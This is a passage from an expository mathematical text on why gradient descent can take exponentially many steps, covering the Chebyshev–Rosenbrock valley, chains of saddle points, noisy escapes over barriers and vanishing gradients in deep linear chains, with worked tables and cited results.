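The first two terms together are never negative, and they cancel only if all the xᵢ have the same absolute value. The last term is zero only if x₁ = 1, so every xᵢ must be 1 or −1 for the polynomial to be zero. The polynomial therefore reaches zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Since the puzzle is NP-complete, computing the lowest value of even a degree-four polynomial is NP-hard.

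## A curved valley with one minimum and exponentially many steps

Gradient descent can need exponentially many steps on a smooth surface whose only stationary point is the global minimum. The usual example is a test function by Yurii Nesterov, which dates from a 1980 paper with V. Skokov according to *Stopping Rules for Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Problems with Additive Noise* (2022). It links many copies of a curved valley that Howard Rosenbrock introduced in 1960, and its usual name is the Chebyshev–Rosenbrock function:

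f(x) = ¼(x₁ − 1)² + ρ[(x₂ − 2x₁² + 1)² + (x₃ − 2x₂² + 1)² + … + (x_n − 2x_(n−1)² + 1)²].

The number ρ sets the steepness of the valley walls. It is 400 below unless stated otherwise.

With two variables there is only one squared bracket. It is zero on the parabola x₂ = 2x₁² − 1, which is the valley floor. The floor passes through (−1, 1), (0, −1) and (1, 1), where the loss is 1, ¼ and 0 respectively.

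At the starting point (−1, 1), the gradient is (−1, 0), so the first steepest descent step increases x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged. The valley floor there runs in the direction (1, −4), 76 degrees away from the step, so the step goes almost straight into the wall. The curvature across the valley is about 13,600 at both the start and the minimum. At the minimum, the curvature along the floor is about 0.03, so the condition number κ is about 460,000.

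With a step size of 1/13,600, gradient descent takes about 360,000 steps along the floor to lower the loss 100-fold. The floor is 4.6 long, only about twice the straight-line distance from the start to the minimum, so unequal curvature causes most of the slowness. With more variables, the floor becomes much longer.

### One stationary point and 2ⁿ⁻¹ swings

Let vᵢ be the bracket x_(i+1) − 2xᵢ² + 1. At a stationary point, the slope in every variable is zero. The slope in xₙ is 2ρv_(n−1), so v_(n−1) = 0. The slope in x_(n−1) is 2ρ(v_(n−2) − 4x_(n−1)v_(n−1)), so v_(n−2) = 0 too. Repeating this step back to x₂ shows that every bracket is zero. The slope in x₁ is then ½(x₁ − 1), so x₁ = 1, and the zero brackets make all the other variables 1 as well. This is the only stationary point, so the surface has no saddles and no other minima.

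On the valley floor every bracket is zero, so each variable determines the next by x_(i+1) = 2xᵢ² − 1. If x₁ = cos θ, the double-angle formula gives x₂ = cos 2θ, x₃ = cos 4θ and, in general,

x_n = cos(2ⁿ⁻¹θ).

The Chebyshev polynomial T_k turns cos θ into cos kθ, so x_n = T_k(x₁) with k = 2ⁿ⁻¹. As x₁ moves from −1 to 1, x₂ goes from 1 to −1 and back, x₃ does so twice, and x_n makes 2ⁿ⁻¹ crossings between −1 and 1. For n = 10, that is 512 crossings, so the floor is between 1,024 and 2,046 long, although its ends, (−1, 1, …, 1) and (1, 1, …, 1), are only 2 apart.

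### Jarre's lower bound

In *On Nesterov's Smooth Chebyshev-Rosenbrock Function* (2011), Florian Jarre considered paths of straight segments that start at (−1, 1, …, 1) and always go downhill. Every such path needs at least 0.72 × 1.618ⁿ segments to reduce the loss by 75 percent. When ρ is at least 400, it needs at least 1.44 × 1.618ⁿ segments to reach the minimum, which is about 180 for n = 10 and about 40 billion for n = 50.

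The segments must be short because the corridor around the curved floor is narrow. The loss at the start is 1, so a path that never climbs keeps ρvᵢ² at or below 1, and each vᵢ stays between −0.05 and 0.05. On a straight segment where xᵢ changes by w, the term 2xᵢ² departs from a straight line by up to w²/2. The corridor is 0.1 wide, so w is at most about 0.45, and each crossing by x_(n−1) takes several segments. A path can cut some crossings short within the corridor's width, and Jarre's bound grows more slowly than the 2ⁿ⁻¹ crossings on the exact floor.

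Gradient descent with a step size of at most 1/L follows a path of this kind, because the loss falls all the way along each step. The bound does not apply to a method that can jump over a valley wall. The straight line from the start to the minimum changes only x₁, and the loss halfway along it is about 1,600. The first gradient is (−1, 0, …, 0), so a single step of size 2 would land on the minimum. That step size is about 20,000 times the stability limit 2/L, and this works only from this exact start.

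### The clash with the general theorem

In the part of the corridor where every variable is between −1 and 1, L is at most about 20,000 for any number of variables. The general theorem's bound of 2LΔ/ε² steps then guarantees a gradient of length 0.01 or less within 400 million steps. For n = 50, Jarre's bound is 100 times that number, and the minimum is the only stationary point.

Cartis, Gould and Toint (2012), in *A note about the complexity of minimizing Nesterov's smooth Chebyshev–Rosenbrock function*, resolved the apparent contradiction by finding points with small gradients very close to the start. Such points must exist away from the minimum if a method provably reaches a small gradient before it could have reached the minimum.

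The slope of the floor explains them. If x₁ increases by a small amount δ from −1, staying on the floor requires x₂ to change by 4δ, x₃ by 16δ and x_n by 4ⁿ⁻¹δ. The loss falls by only δ over a distance slightly more than 4ⁿ⁻¹δ, so the slope along the floor is about 1/4ⁿ⁻¹, or about 0.000004 for ten variables. The gradient at the start has length 1 only because it points almost entirely into the walls.

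Gradient descent quickly removes the part of the gradient that points into the valley walls. Near the start, the curvatures across the valley all lie between about 7,200 and 20,000, so each step of size 1/20,000 shrinks this part to at most 0.64 of its length. The gradient falls below 0.01 after about 11 steps when there are more than four variables. With 50 variables, after 150 steps in exact arithmetic, the gradient would be about 10⁻²⁹, but the loss would still be above 0.9999.

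Cartis and colleagues tested methods that use the Hessian. They ran 50 steps of a cubic regularisation method for up to n = 20 variables, and the smallest gradient it found shrank exponentially with n. Trust-region methods, which limit each step to a region where they trust a local model of the loss, reached an approximate minimum within ten steps. Cartis and colleagues expected steepest descent to behave in the same way but thought this would be hard to verify, since rounding errors often make it stall even with two variables.

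The 2022 work on stopping rules later tested gradient descent with ρ = 1, the same starting point and a small random error in every gradient. With an error of length 0.001, the method stopped once the length of the true gradient was at most about 0.003.

| Variables n | Slope of the floor at the start | Steps before stopping | Loss at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.061 | 2,477 | 0.0011 |
| 5 | 0.0038 | 15,765 | 0.0049 |
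| 7 | 0.00024 | 103 | 0.98 |

With three or five variables, the slope of the valley floor at the start is above the stopping threshold, so the method had to continue towards the minimum. With seven, the slope is below the threshold, and the run ended 0.036 from where it began.

Cartis and colleagues point out a gap in this reconciliation. It relies on the iterates staying where L is moderate, but the region below the starting height also contains points with enormous coordinates. For example, if x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1.04 and all later brackets are zero, the loss is 0.89, but x₃ is 1.16, x₅ is 4.8, x₆ is 45 and x₈ is about 34 million. The curvature at such points grows at least exponentially with n. If the iterates went there, the general theorem's step count would grow with it, and there would be no conflict to explain.

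In their experiments x_n never exceeded 1, but they could not prove that it never would. This uncertainty does not affect the first few hundred steps of gradient descent, which stay within about 0.0001 of the start when ρ is 400.

### What this means for the PL constant

The function satisfies the PL condition on every bounded region, but with a tiny constant μ. The condition holds because the function is a sum of n squares, and the matrix of first derivatives of the n terms being squared is triangular with no zeros on its diagonal, so it is invertible everywhere.

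Under PL, the loss falls by 75 percent within (L/μ) ln 4 steps. By Jarre's bound, that number must be at least 0.72 × 1.618ⁿ, so μ is at most about 1.9L/1.618ⁿ. For n = 50 and L = 20,000, this limit is 0.0000014.

The gradient near the start gives a much stronger limit on μ. Half its square is about 0.47/16ⁿ⁻¹ at a height of almost 1, so μ can be no larger than that. The smallest curvature at the minimum has the same value. Both are this small because a small change in x₁ requires a change 4ⁿ⁻¹ times as large in x_n.

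| Variables n | Crossings by x_n | Jarre's minimum number of steps | Slope of the floor at the start | Upper limit on μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 180 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 20 | 520,000 | 22,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 50 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁶⁰ |

For ten variables, κ is at least 3 × 10¹⁵, so the PL rate guarantees a 75 percent drop in the loss only after about 4 × 10¹⁵ steps. The absence of saddles and bad minima therefore does not usefully limit the number of steps.

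### How path length enters the step count

The number of steps depends on the square of the path's length. With step size 1/L, a step of length s lowers the loss by at least ½Ls², by the descent inequality. If N steps cover a total length ℓ, the total fall is smallest when all steps are equally long, and it is then Lℓ²/(2N). So if the loss falls by h,

N ≥ Lℓ²/(2h).

A path twice as long with the same drop in loss needs at least four times as many steps, because the slope is half as steep on average and each step is half as long.

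On the Chebyshev–Rosenbrock function with ten variables, x₁₀ travels a distance of 512 while x₁ goes from −1 to 0, and the loss falls by 0.75. If gradient descent follows the valley floor that far, it needs at least 3.5 billion steps. Jarre's figure of 180 is much lower because it counts only the straight segments that fit into the corridor, and gradient descent takes far shorter steps than the corridor allows.

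A long path is a different problem from ill-conditioning. Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas (2019) proved in *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow* that on a quadratic bowl, the path is longer than the straight line by at most a factor of order √(log κ), which is about 6 for κ = 10¹⁵. Under the PL condition, the factor is at most of order √κ, which does not rule out very long paths when μ is tiny. With ten variables, the valley floor here is between 512 and 1,023 times as long as the straight line.

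Methods that correct for unequal curvature still have to follow the valley. Gürbüzbalaban and Overton (2012), in *On Nesterov's nonsmooth Chebyshev–Rosenbrock functions*, report that the step count of Newton's method typically grows exponentially with n. In their experiments with ρ = 1, BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the inverse Hessian from successive gradients, took about 6,700 steps to bring the loss below 10⁻¹⁵ with eight variables and nearly 50,000 with ten.

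These counts depend on how closely a method follows the valley floor. In *A nonsmooth nonconvex descent algorithm* (2019), a method that uses the Hessian took 31,600 steps with ten variables. With an initial search radius of 15, it took only 19 because it jumped over most of the bends. Methods often skip some of the bends by accident, so the function is a poor way to compare their speed.

A version with absolute values in place of the squared brackets is even harder. It also has only one stationary point, but its valley floor is a sharp crease. *Subgradient Regularization* (2025) compared several methods on it, each from ten random starts. With eight and ten variables, every method except the two the paper introduces often failed to reach the target accuracy within 1,000 seconds. In earlier tests with 20 variables, two established methods stalled at a loss of about 0.818, although the surface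 has no stationary point at that height.

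## Saddle points and barriers

The curved valley has no stationary point except its minimum. Many other non-convex surfaces have saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some nearby points have lower loss. Gradient descent escapes a single saddle in only a few steps, but it can take exponentially many to get past a row of them.

Near a strict saddle with one upward and one downward direction, the surface looks like x² − y², apart from scaling. Gradient descent with step size η = 1/4 halves x and multiplies y by 1.5 at each step. Reaching y = 1 takes 35 steps from y = 10⁻⁶ and 69 steps from y = 10⁻¹². In general, if the downward curvature is −γ, each step multiplies y by 1 + ηγ, so reaching y = 1 from a small starting value y₀ takes about ln(1/y₀)/(ηγ) steps when ηγ is small.

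Gradient descent from a random start rarely stays near one saddle for long. If the starting value of y is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the chance of needing more than t steps to escape is 1/1.5ᵗ. The median is two steps, and about one start in a million needs more than 34.

### Almost every start escapes

On x² − y², gradient descent converges to the saddle only if it starts with y exactly zero. These starts form a line, which has no area, so a random start has zero probability of landing on it. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that gradient descent from a random start also has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle on a surface with continuous second derivatives, provided the step size is below 1/L and the distribution of starts has a density.

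The proof starts in a small neighbourhood of the saddle. A theorem about dynamical systems shows that the points that stay there and converge to the saddle lie on a sheet with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so the sheet has zero volume. The proof then traces this sheet backwards through the gradient descent steps. With a step size below 1/L, no two points step to the same place and the reverse of a step is smooth, so each backward step takes a set of zero volume to another set of zero volume. The union of all these sets also has zero volume.

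This version handles at most countably many saddles. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2016) removes that restriction, which matters for symmetric problems whose saddles form curves. It also replaces the global constant L with a bound that holds inside a convex region that gradient descent never leaves.

The strictness condition is necessary. On x³, whose saddle at zero is not strict, gradient descent with step size η converges to the saddle from every start between 0 and 1/(3η). *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025) covers a method that tries an initial step size and shrinks it until the loss falls enough. Its theorem holds for almost all initial step sizes but not all. In one counterexample, the surface is the bowl ½‖x‖² outside radius 2 and has a strict saddle at the origin, so a first step of size 1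 from anywhere outside that radius lands on the saddle.

None of these theorems limits the number of steps. They guarantee only that gradient descent does not stay at a strict saddle forever.

### Saddles in a row

Du, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, built a smooth surface on which the wait grows from saddle to saddle. Its basic unit has two parameters and two saddles, at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and a minimum at (2, 2). Apart from constants, the surface is

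½(Lx₂² − γx₁²) near (0, 0),

½(L(x₁ − 2)² − γx₂²) near (2, 0),

½(L(x₁ − 2)² + L(x₂ − 2)²) near (2, 2).

At (0, 0) the way out is along x₁, and at (2, 0) it is along x₂. While gradient descent waits at (0, 0), x₁ grows by a factor of 1 + ηγ per step, but the surface curves upward in x₂, so each step also multiplies x₂ by 1 − ηL. If the wait lasts t₁ steps, the path arrives at (2, 0) with x₂ smaller by a factor of (1 − ηL)^t₁. It then needs s more steps to bring x₂ back up to 1, where

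(1 + ηγ)ˢ (1 − ηL)^t₁ x₂ ≥ 1

and x₂ is the starting value, which is at most 1. Taking logarithms, and using ln(1 + ηγ) ≤ ηγ and ln(1 − ηL) ≤ −ηL, gives s ≥ (L/γ)t₁. The total time to leave both saddles is therefore at least

t₁ + (L/γ)t₁ = ((L + γ)/γ) t₁.

With more parameters, the surface has more saddles, and gradient descent escapes each one along the next coordinate. The later coordinates shrink while gradient descent is near the earlier saddles, so each saddle multiplies the total time by at least (L + γ)/γ.

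The table shows this process for L = γ and ηL = ½, so each coordinate either halves or grows by half at each step, as on x² − y². Every coordinate starts at 0.1, the path leaves a saddle when that saddle's coordinate reaches 1, and travel between saddles counts as zero steps.

| Saddle | Size of the escaping coordinate on arrival | Steps to leave | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 |
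| 2 | 0.0016 | 16 | 22 |
| 3 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 44 | 66 |
| 4 | 1 × 10⁻²¹ | 119 | 185 |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁷ | 322 | 507 |
| 6 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴ | 873 | 1,380 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁸²⁸⁴ | 47,045 | 74,561 |

The wait at each saddle is only logarithmic in the distance, but the distance shrinks exponentially with the time already spent, so the wait is proportional to that time. The total here grows about 2.7-fold per saddle, and the bound guarantees a factor of 2. A computer using standard double-precision arithmetic would not get as far as the table does. During the wait at saddle 6, the coordinate that has to escape from saddle 7 falls below the smallest number the computer can represent, so gradient descent never leaves saddle 7.

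To prove a theorem with this unit, Du and colleagues joined the pieces with smooth polynomials and reflected the surface across every axis, so that the saddles lie inside the domain instead of on its edge. The resulting surface has d parameters and 2ᵈ symmetric minima. If the start is uniformly random in the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ and the step size is at most the inverse of the smoothness constant, then with probability one gradient descent stays at least a fixed distance from every minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. In their construction L = eγ, so the bound is 3.72^(d−1) steps, about 69 billion for d = 20. A Gaussian start does not avoid this slowdown.

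This slowness comes from the surface itself, which moves every path closer to the later saddles, whereas a long wait at a single saddle comes from an unlucky starting point. It is consistent with the 1/ε² theorem because the gradient becomes tiny near the saddles.

In the theorem's construction, all the minima lie outside the cube that contains the starting points. Du and colleagues believe a similar construction would work with the minima inside, but they did not prove it.

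Even with only two parameters, gradient descent can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of saddles. Zuo (2020), in *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in ℝ²*, arranged n square blocks as a staircase, with a saddle at the centre of each block except the last, which holds the minimum. The path leaves the blocks alternately to the right and upwards. While x₁ escapes one saddle, x₂ shrinks towards the centre line of the block, and in the next block x₂ escapes while x₁ shrinks. Each escape takes about L/γ times as many steps as the one before, so the total is on the order of (L/γ)ⁿ steps if L is at least 2γ. The factor is L/γ instead of (L + γ)/γ because each coordinate shrinks near only one saddle before it has to escape.

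Zuo's theorem assumes a start near the centre line of the first block, and the surface lacks second derivatives in places. In simulations with nine saddles, gradient descent eventually got stuck at one of them, while a version that added random noise at every step reached the minimum.

### A little noise

Noise stops the escaping coordinate from shrinking indefinitely. Suppose that on arrival at each saddle in the table, a random push moves this coordinate to a distance of at least 10⁻⁶ from the saddle. Gradient descent then leaves every saddle within 35 steps, whatever happened earlier, so ten saddles take at most 350 steps instead of 74,561.

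*How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of perturbed gradient descent that takes ordinary steps until the gradient becomes small. It then jumps to a random point in a small ball around its position and continues with ordinary steps. It makes no further jump for a fixed number of steps, and if the loss has not fallen enough by then, it stops and returns the point from before the jump.

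The dimension d has little effect on how long gradient descent takes to escape a saddle point. A random jump of length r has a component of only about r/√d in any particular direction. With a million parameters, that is a thousandth of the jump, which gradient descent on x² − y² makes up in 17 extra steps. Earlier analyses of noisy gradient descent required a number of steps that grew at least as fast as d³.

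The proof is difficult because a general surface is only roughly quadratic near a saddle, so the set of points from which gradient descent stays stuck can have a complicated shape. Jin and colleagues showed that this set is a thin band. Their simpler 2019 proof considers two runs that start a tiny distance apart along the direction of steepest downward curvature. The distance between them grows exponentially, so at least one soon moves far from the saddle. By the previous section's bound on path length, gradient descent can travel far in a limited number of steps only by lowering the loss. At least one run therefore lowers the loss substantially, so the band is narrower than the initial distance between the runs, and a random jump is very unlikely to land in it.

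Let ρ again limit how fast the Hessian can change, and suppose that the downward curvature at a saddle point is at least √(ρε) in size. Ignoring logarithmic factors, an escape takes about L/√(ρε) steps and lowers the loss by about √(ε³/ρ). The average decrease is therefore about ε²/L per step, the same order as for an ordinary step with a gradient of length ε. For L = ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, an escape takes about 10 steps and lowers the loss by about 0.001. If the loss starts at a height Δ above its minimum, the method can therefore take only about LΔ/ε² steps in total, including both ordinary steps and escapes. The full 2017 bound multiplies this by the fourth power of a logarithm that contains d.

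The noise in stochastic gradient descent helps it escape a saddle point only if the noise has a component in the escape direction. Du and colleagues expect that without such a component, stochastic gradient descent also needs exponentially many steps in the worst case. The 2019 paper therefore adds artificial noise to the stochastic gradients as well. If the gradient estimates vary smoothly from point to point, the number of steps remains about 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. Otherwise, the proven bound is d times larger.

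### Where plain gradient descent is fast

In many problems in machine learning and signal processing, every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict. Jin and colleagues list phase retrieval, dictionary learning and matrix completion as examples. These properties do not guarantee that plain gradient descent is fast, because the surface that Du and colleagues built also has them along the whole path. Speed depends on whether, while gradient descent is near one saddle, it loses the displacement it needs to escape another.

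Finding the leading eigenvector of a matrix M is a simple case where it stays open. The loss is ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖², and M has eigenvalues λ₁ > λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The stationary points are the origin and the eigenvectors, each scaled to length √λᵢ, and only those for λ₁ are minima. A step multiplies the component of x along eigenvector i by

1 + η(λᵢ − ‖x‖²).

At the saddle for λᵢ, the squared length of x is λᵢ, so near that saddle the component of x along the leading eigenvector grows by a factor of about 1 + η(λ₁ − λᵢ) per step. The same direction leads out of every saddle, so growth in this component near one saddle carries over to the next.

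Phase retrieval behaves similarly. The task is to recover n unknown numbers x* from squared measurements (a·x*)², with a known vector a for each measurement. It arises in X-ray crystallography, where sensors record the intensity of a wave but not its phase. The loss is the average squared error of the predicted squares. *Gradient Descent with Random Initialization* (Chen, Chi et al., 2018) proves that gradient descent with a fixed step size and a random start needs on the order of log n + log(1/ε) steps to reach a relative error of ε. The theorem assumes that the vectors a are Gaussian and that the number of measurements exceeds n by a factor that is a power of a logarithm.

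With infinitely many measurements and x* scaled to length 1, one step multiplies the component of x along x* by 1 + 3η(1 − ‖x‖²) and the rest of x by 1 + η(1 − 3‖x‖²). The saddles are the points perpendicular to x* with ‖x‖² = ⅓. Near them, the component along x* grows by a factor of 1 + 2η per step, or 20 percent for η = 0.1. For a random starting point of length 1 in n dimensions, this component is about 1/√n. At that rate, it grows to 1 in about 19 steps for n = 1,000 and 38 for n = 1,000,000.

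Most of the proof shows that using a finite number of measurements changes this behavior very little. In experiments with up to 1,000 unknowns and ten measurements per unknown, the error stayed nearly flat for a few tens of steps and then fell steadily, and the estimate was correct to five digits after about 200 steps.

Low-rank matrix factorisation extends the example ½(ab − 1)² to matrices. It writes a matrix Σ of rank d as UVᵀ by minimising ½‖UVᵀ − Σ‖². *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Asymmetric Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (Ye and Du, 2021) gave the first proof that plain gradient descent from a random start solves this in polynomially many steps. The number of steps is on the order of 1/(ησ_d) times the sum of a logarithm of the starting scale and a logarithm of the accuracy, where σ_d is the smallest nonzero singular value of Σ. In the proof, the average of U and V grows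 towards the solution while their difference stays small, much as a + b grows and a − b shrinks near the saddle of ½(ab − 1)².

The theorem requires a small initialization and a step size that shrinks with the square of the initialization scale, which Ye and Du consider far stricter than necessary. *Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2023) cites a later proof, also for small random initializations, with a step count of order (σ₁/σ_d)³ log(1/ε). Here σ₁ and σ_d are the largest and d-th largest singular values, and the constant depends on the rank.

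Gradient descent can pass several saddles along its path. In matrix sensing, the task is to recover a matrix of rank r from linear measurements. *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent in Over-parameterized Models* (2025) cites a proof that, on this task, gradient descent from a small random start meets at most r saddles and still converges linearly.

In the simplest case, the components of the matrix do not interact, and all of them grow from the start at different rates. With singular values of 4, 2 and 1, a step size of 0.1 and a starting size of 0.001, they grow 100-fold in 14, 26 and 49 steps. The loss levels off between these times, but the waits overlap, so the total wait is that of the slowest component. On the surface of Du and colleagues, each component shrinks until the one before it has finished growing, and only then starts to grow.

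### Barriers

Unlike a saddle point, a local minimum above the lowest loss has no way down. With a step size of at most 1/L, the loss falls throughout each step, so gradient descent cannot cross the ridge around such a minimum. Random starts don't prevent this, because the set of starting points that lead to the minimum has positive volume. Noise can carry the path over the ridge, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the ridge's height.

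Suppose that each gradient estimate has Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction. To climb as fast as gradient descent would descend, the noise must cancel the slope and then supply an equal push uphill, so it must average 2‖∇f‖ in the uphill direction. The probability of this falls by a factor of about exp(−(2‖∇f‖)²/(2σ²)) with each step, and each step gains a height of about η‖∇f‖². Over a total climb of h, the slope cancels out, and the probability is about exp(−2h/(ησ²)). The expected waiting time is roughly the inverse,

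exp(2h/(ησ²)) steps.

For h = σ = 1, that is about 22,000 steps with η = 0.2 and about 490 million with η = 0.1, since halving the step size squares the number of steps.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, proved upper and lower bounds on the average time to reach the global minimum of a surface with many minima. This time is about exp(E/η), where the energy E depends on the barriers, the noise and the starting point. They compute E from a network that links the stationary points. Each link has a weight, which is zero for going downhill and, with Gaussian noise, 2/σ² times the height gained for going uphill.

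The energy depends on the worst trap that the path might fall into, even if the trap lies in the wrong direction. In the paper's example, three minima lie in a row. The run starts near the middle one, with the global minimum on one side and a trap deeper than the middle minimum on the other. Most of the average time comes from runs that fall into this trap first, so the relevant height is measured from the bottom of the trap to the top of the pass between the middle minimum and the global one. In 500 runs at each of several step sizes, the logarithm of the average time grew in proportion to 1/η, with a slope close to the predicted one.

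The energy E is zero for every start exactly when the surface has no spurious minima (local minima that are not global). The time then grows more slowly than any exponential in 1/η. Saddles add nothing to E because the theorem assumes noise in every direction, which pushes the path off a saddle.

Even when the energy is zero, a run can be long. The theorem describes how the time changes on one fixed surface as η tends to zero, but it does not limit how the time grows with the number of parameters. The curved valley of the previous section has no barrier, yet the number of steps needed to follow its floor grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

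Barriers can take longer to cross when there are many parameters, because the step size must be smaller. Near a minimum, the noise keeps each parameter moving, which adds about ησ²/4 per parameter to the average loss, whatever the curvature. For σ = 1 and 100 parameters, keeping this excess below 1 requires η ≤ 0.04. Crossing a barrier of height 1 then takes about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, steps. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026) proves a slowdown of this kind for losses that are sums of one-parameter functions. If every parameter starts in a spurious minimum, a fixed step size small enough for an accurate final answer makes the expected time exponential in the number of parameters. A step size that starts large and then decays can be exponentially faster, because the large steps cross the barriers before the small steps reduce the noise.

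## Deep chains of multiplications

Gradient descent leaves a single strict saddle quickly because the downward curvature there is not small. In a deep network, the curvature can vanish along with the slope. Each layer multiplies its input by a set of weights, so the slope in one weight contains the product of the weights in all the other layers. The simplest model has k numbers and a target y:

f(w) = ½(w₁w₂⋯w_k − y)².

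With k = 2 and y = 1, this is the loss from the first section. If p is the product of all k numbers, the slope with respect to any one of them is (p − y) times the product of the other k − 1. When most of the numbers are smaller than 1 in absolute value, that slope shrinks exponentially with depth. Sepp Hochreiter described this vanishing gradient problem in a 1991 diploma thesis.

### A plateau

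Suppose each number starts as a random draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of ln|w| is then −0.635, so the product of k numbers typically has size exp(−0.635k), which is about 10⁻¹⁴ for k = 50.

The average of the squared product is 1 at every depth, but rare draws with very large products account for almost all of it. Xavier initialization, a standard way to choose starting weights, keeps this average constant, which does not stop the typical product from vanishing. Orvieto, Kohler and colleagues (2021), in *Vanishing Curvature and the Power of Adaptive Methods*, showed that rescaling the starting values does not solve the problem either. If the numbers are drawn uniformly between −τ and τ, the typical product neither shrinks nor grows exponentially only when τ = e, and its mean square then grows with depth k as 2.46ᵏ.

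For k = 50 and y = 1, the loss starts at almost exactly ½, where the surface is nearly flat in every direction. The second derivative with respect to two different numbers is about −y times the product of the other 48, which is nearly as small as the slope. The second derivative with respect to a single number is the square of the product of the other 49, or around 10⁻²⁷. Orvieto and colleagues proved that the slopes and curvatures vanish together in this way.

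Such a plateau has no steep direction even though almost all the height remains to be lost, whereas an ill-conditioned bowl is steep in some direction, and a tiny slope on the bowl usually means that little height remains. The plateau also differs from a strict saddle, because the growth factor that carries gradient descent away from the saddle is extremely close to 1 on the plateau.

A chain in which all the numbers start at the same value w₀ shows how long the escape takes. With target 1 and very small steps, each number grows at a rate of about wᵏ⁻¹, and it leaves the plateau after a time of about

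1/((k − 2)w₀ᵏ⁻²).

From w₀ = ½, this time is 32 for k = 10, about 15,000 for k = 20 and 6 × 10¹² for k = 50. The number of steps is the time divided by the step size. For k = 2 the origin is a strict saddle and the time is only about ln(1/w₀), but for k ≥ 3 every curvature at the origin is zero. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) proved the same contrast for matrix layers with small random starting weights of scale s in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*. The escape time is of order log(1/s) for two layers and 1/sᵏ⁻² for three or more.

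### Shamir's theorems

The surface has no bad local minimum, on the plateau or elsewhere. At a stationary point with p ≠ y, the product of any k − 1 of the numbers must be zero, so at least two numbers are zero. Small changes to all the zeros can give the product either sign, and one of the two signs lowers the loss, so every such point is a saddle. The same holds for deep linear networks, whose layers are matrices with no nonlinear function between them, according to the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025).

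Gradient descent can still be slow, as it is in the curved valley. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) considers losses that depend only on the product p. The loss must increase with p above −½ and take lower values somewhere below −½ than anywhere above it, so training has to bring p below −½. Squared error with target −1 and the logistic loss log(1 + eᵖ) both meet these conditions.

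- **Random starts.** Suppose the numbers start as independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1, from a distribution such as the Gaussian or the uniform. With probability exponentially close to 1, gradient descent needs exponentially many steps in k to come within a fixed distance of the lowest loss. This holds even for step sizes that grow exponentially with k, up to some rate.
- **Starts near one.** Suppose every number starts within 1/kᶜ of 1 for some c > 0, and their product is neither tiny nor huge. For any step size below a constant, gradient descent again needs exponentially many steps.
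- **Upper bound.** For squared error with a fixed negative target, a step size of 1/kᶜ for a large enough c gives a loss of at most ε within exp(Õ(k)) · max{1, log(1/ε)} steps, where Õ(k) means k times powers of log k. The starting product must be above the target, the numbers must not be too large, and their sizes must differ from one another by at least an inverse power of k.

The proof for random starts shows that the slope is exponentially small throughout a neighbourhood of the start. Each step is therefore far shorter than the distance to the edge of that neighbourhood, and the loss stays high all the way to the edge.

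### Seven numbers that shrink together

When the numbers start near 1, their product is not small at first, but it must pass through zero to reach a negative target. Shamir plotted a run with seven numbers that started near 1 and a target of −1. All seven shrink together, and their product soon falls almost to zero, where the loss is nearly flat. After a long time, one number turns negative. The other six then grow again, and the loss drops to zero.

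The wait depends on how much the numbers differ. When the steps are small, w_j² changes at the rate −2p(p − y), which is the same for every j, so the differences between the squares stay constant. If one number starts at 0.9 and the rest at 1, its square stays 0.19 below the others. The others are therefore still at √0.19 ≈ 0.44 when the smallest reaches zero, and the slope that moves it across zero is 0.44ᵏ⁻¹.

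| Depth k | Slope as the smallest number reaches zero | Steps of size 0.01 to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.007 | about 3,700 |
| 20 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | about 93 million |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | about 4 × 10¹⁸ |

If all the numbers start at exactly 1, they stay equal and approach zero without ever crossing it.

### The same test with matrices

Shamir then replaced each number with a 25 × 25 matrix and set the target to −I, the negative identity matrix. The experiment covered depths 2 to 8, with 50 runs for each combination of depth and starting scheme. Each run used a step size of 0.001 and ended when the loss fell below 0.1 or after a billion steps.

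| Starting matrices | Steps as depth grew |
|---|---|
| Gaussian entries with variance 1/25 (Xavier) | Exponential growth |
| Identity plus noise of variance 1/(25k) | No exponential growth |
| Identity plus noise of variance 1/(25k)² | Exponential growth |

The averages include only runs that finished, so they understate the time wherever some runs reached the cap. Shamir also tried other targets and found that exponential slowness was not particularly common. A single number has to pass through zero to change sign, but a matrix can move around the zero matrix.

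The larger noise did not always help. Wu, Wang and Ma (2019), in *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks*, used it in six-layer networks, also with target −I, and only two of five runs escaped a saddle region within the steps allowed.

### Width

A random layer with m neurons and Gaussian weights of variance 1/m multiplies the squared length of a signal by a random factor that averages 1 and varies by about √(2/m), so a wide layer changes the length only slightly. The combined effect of 50 such layers depends strongly on m.

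| Width m | Typical length after 50 layers, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
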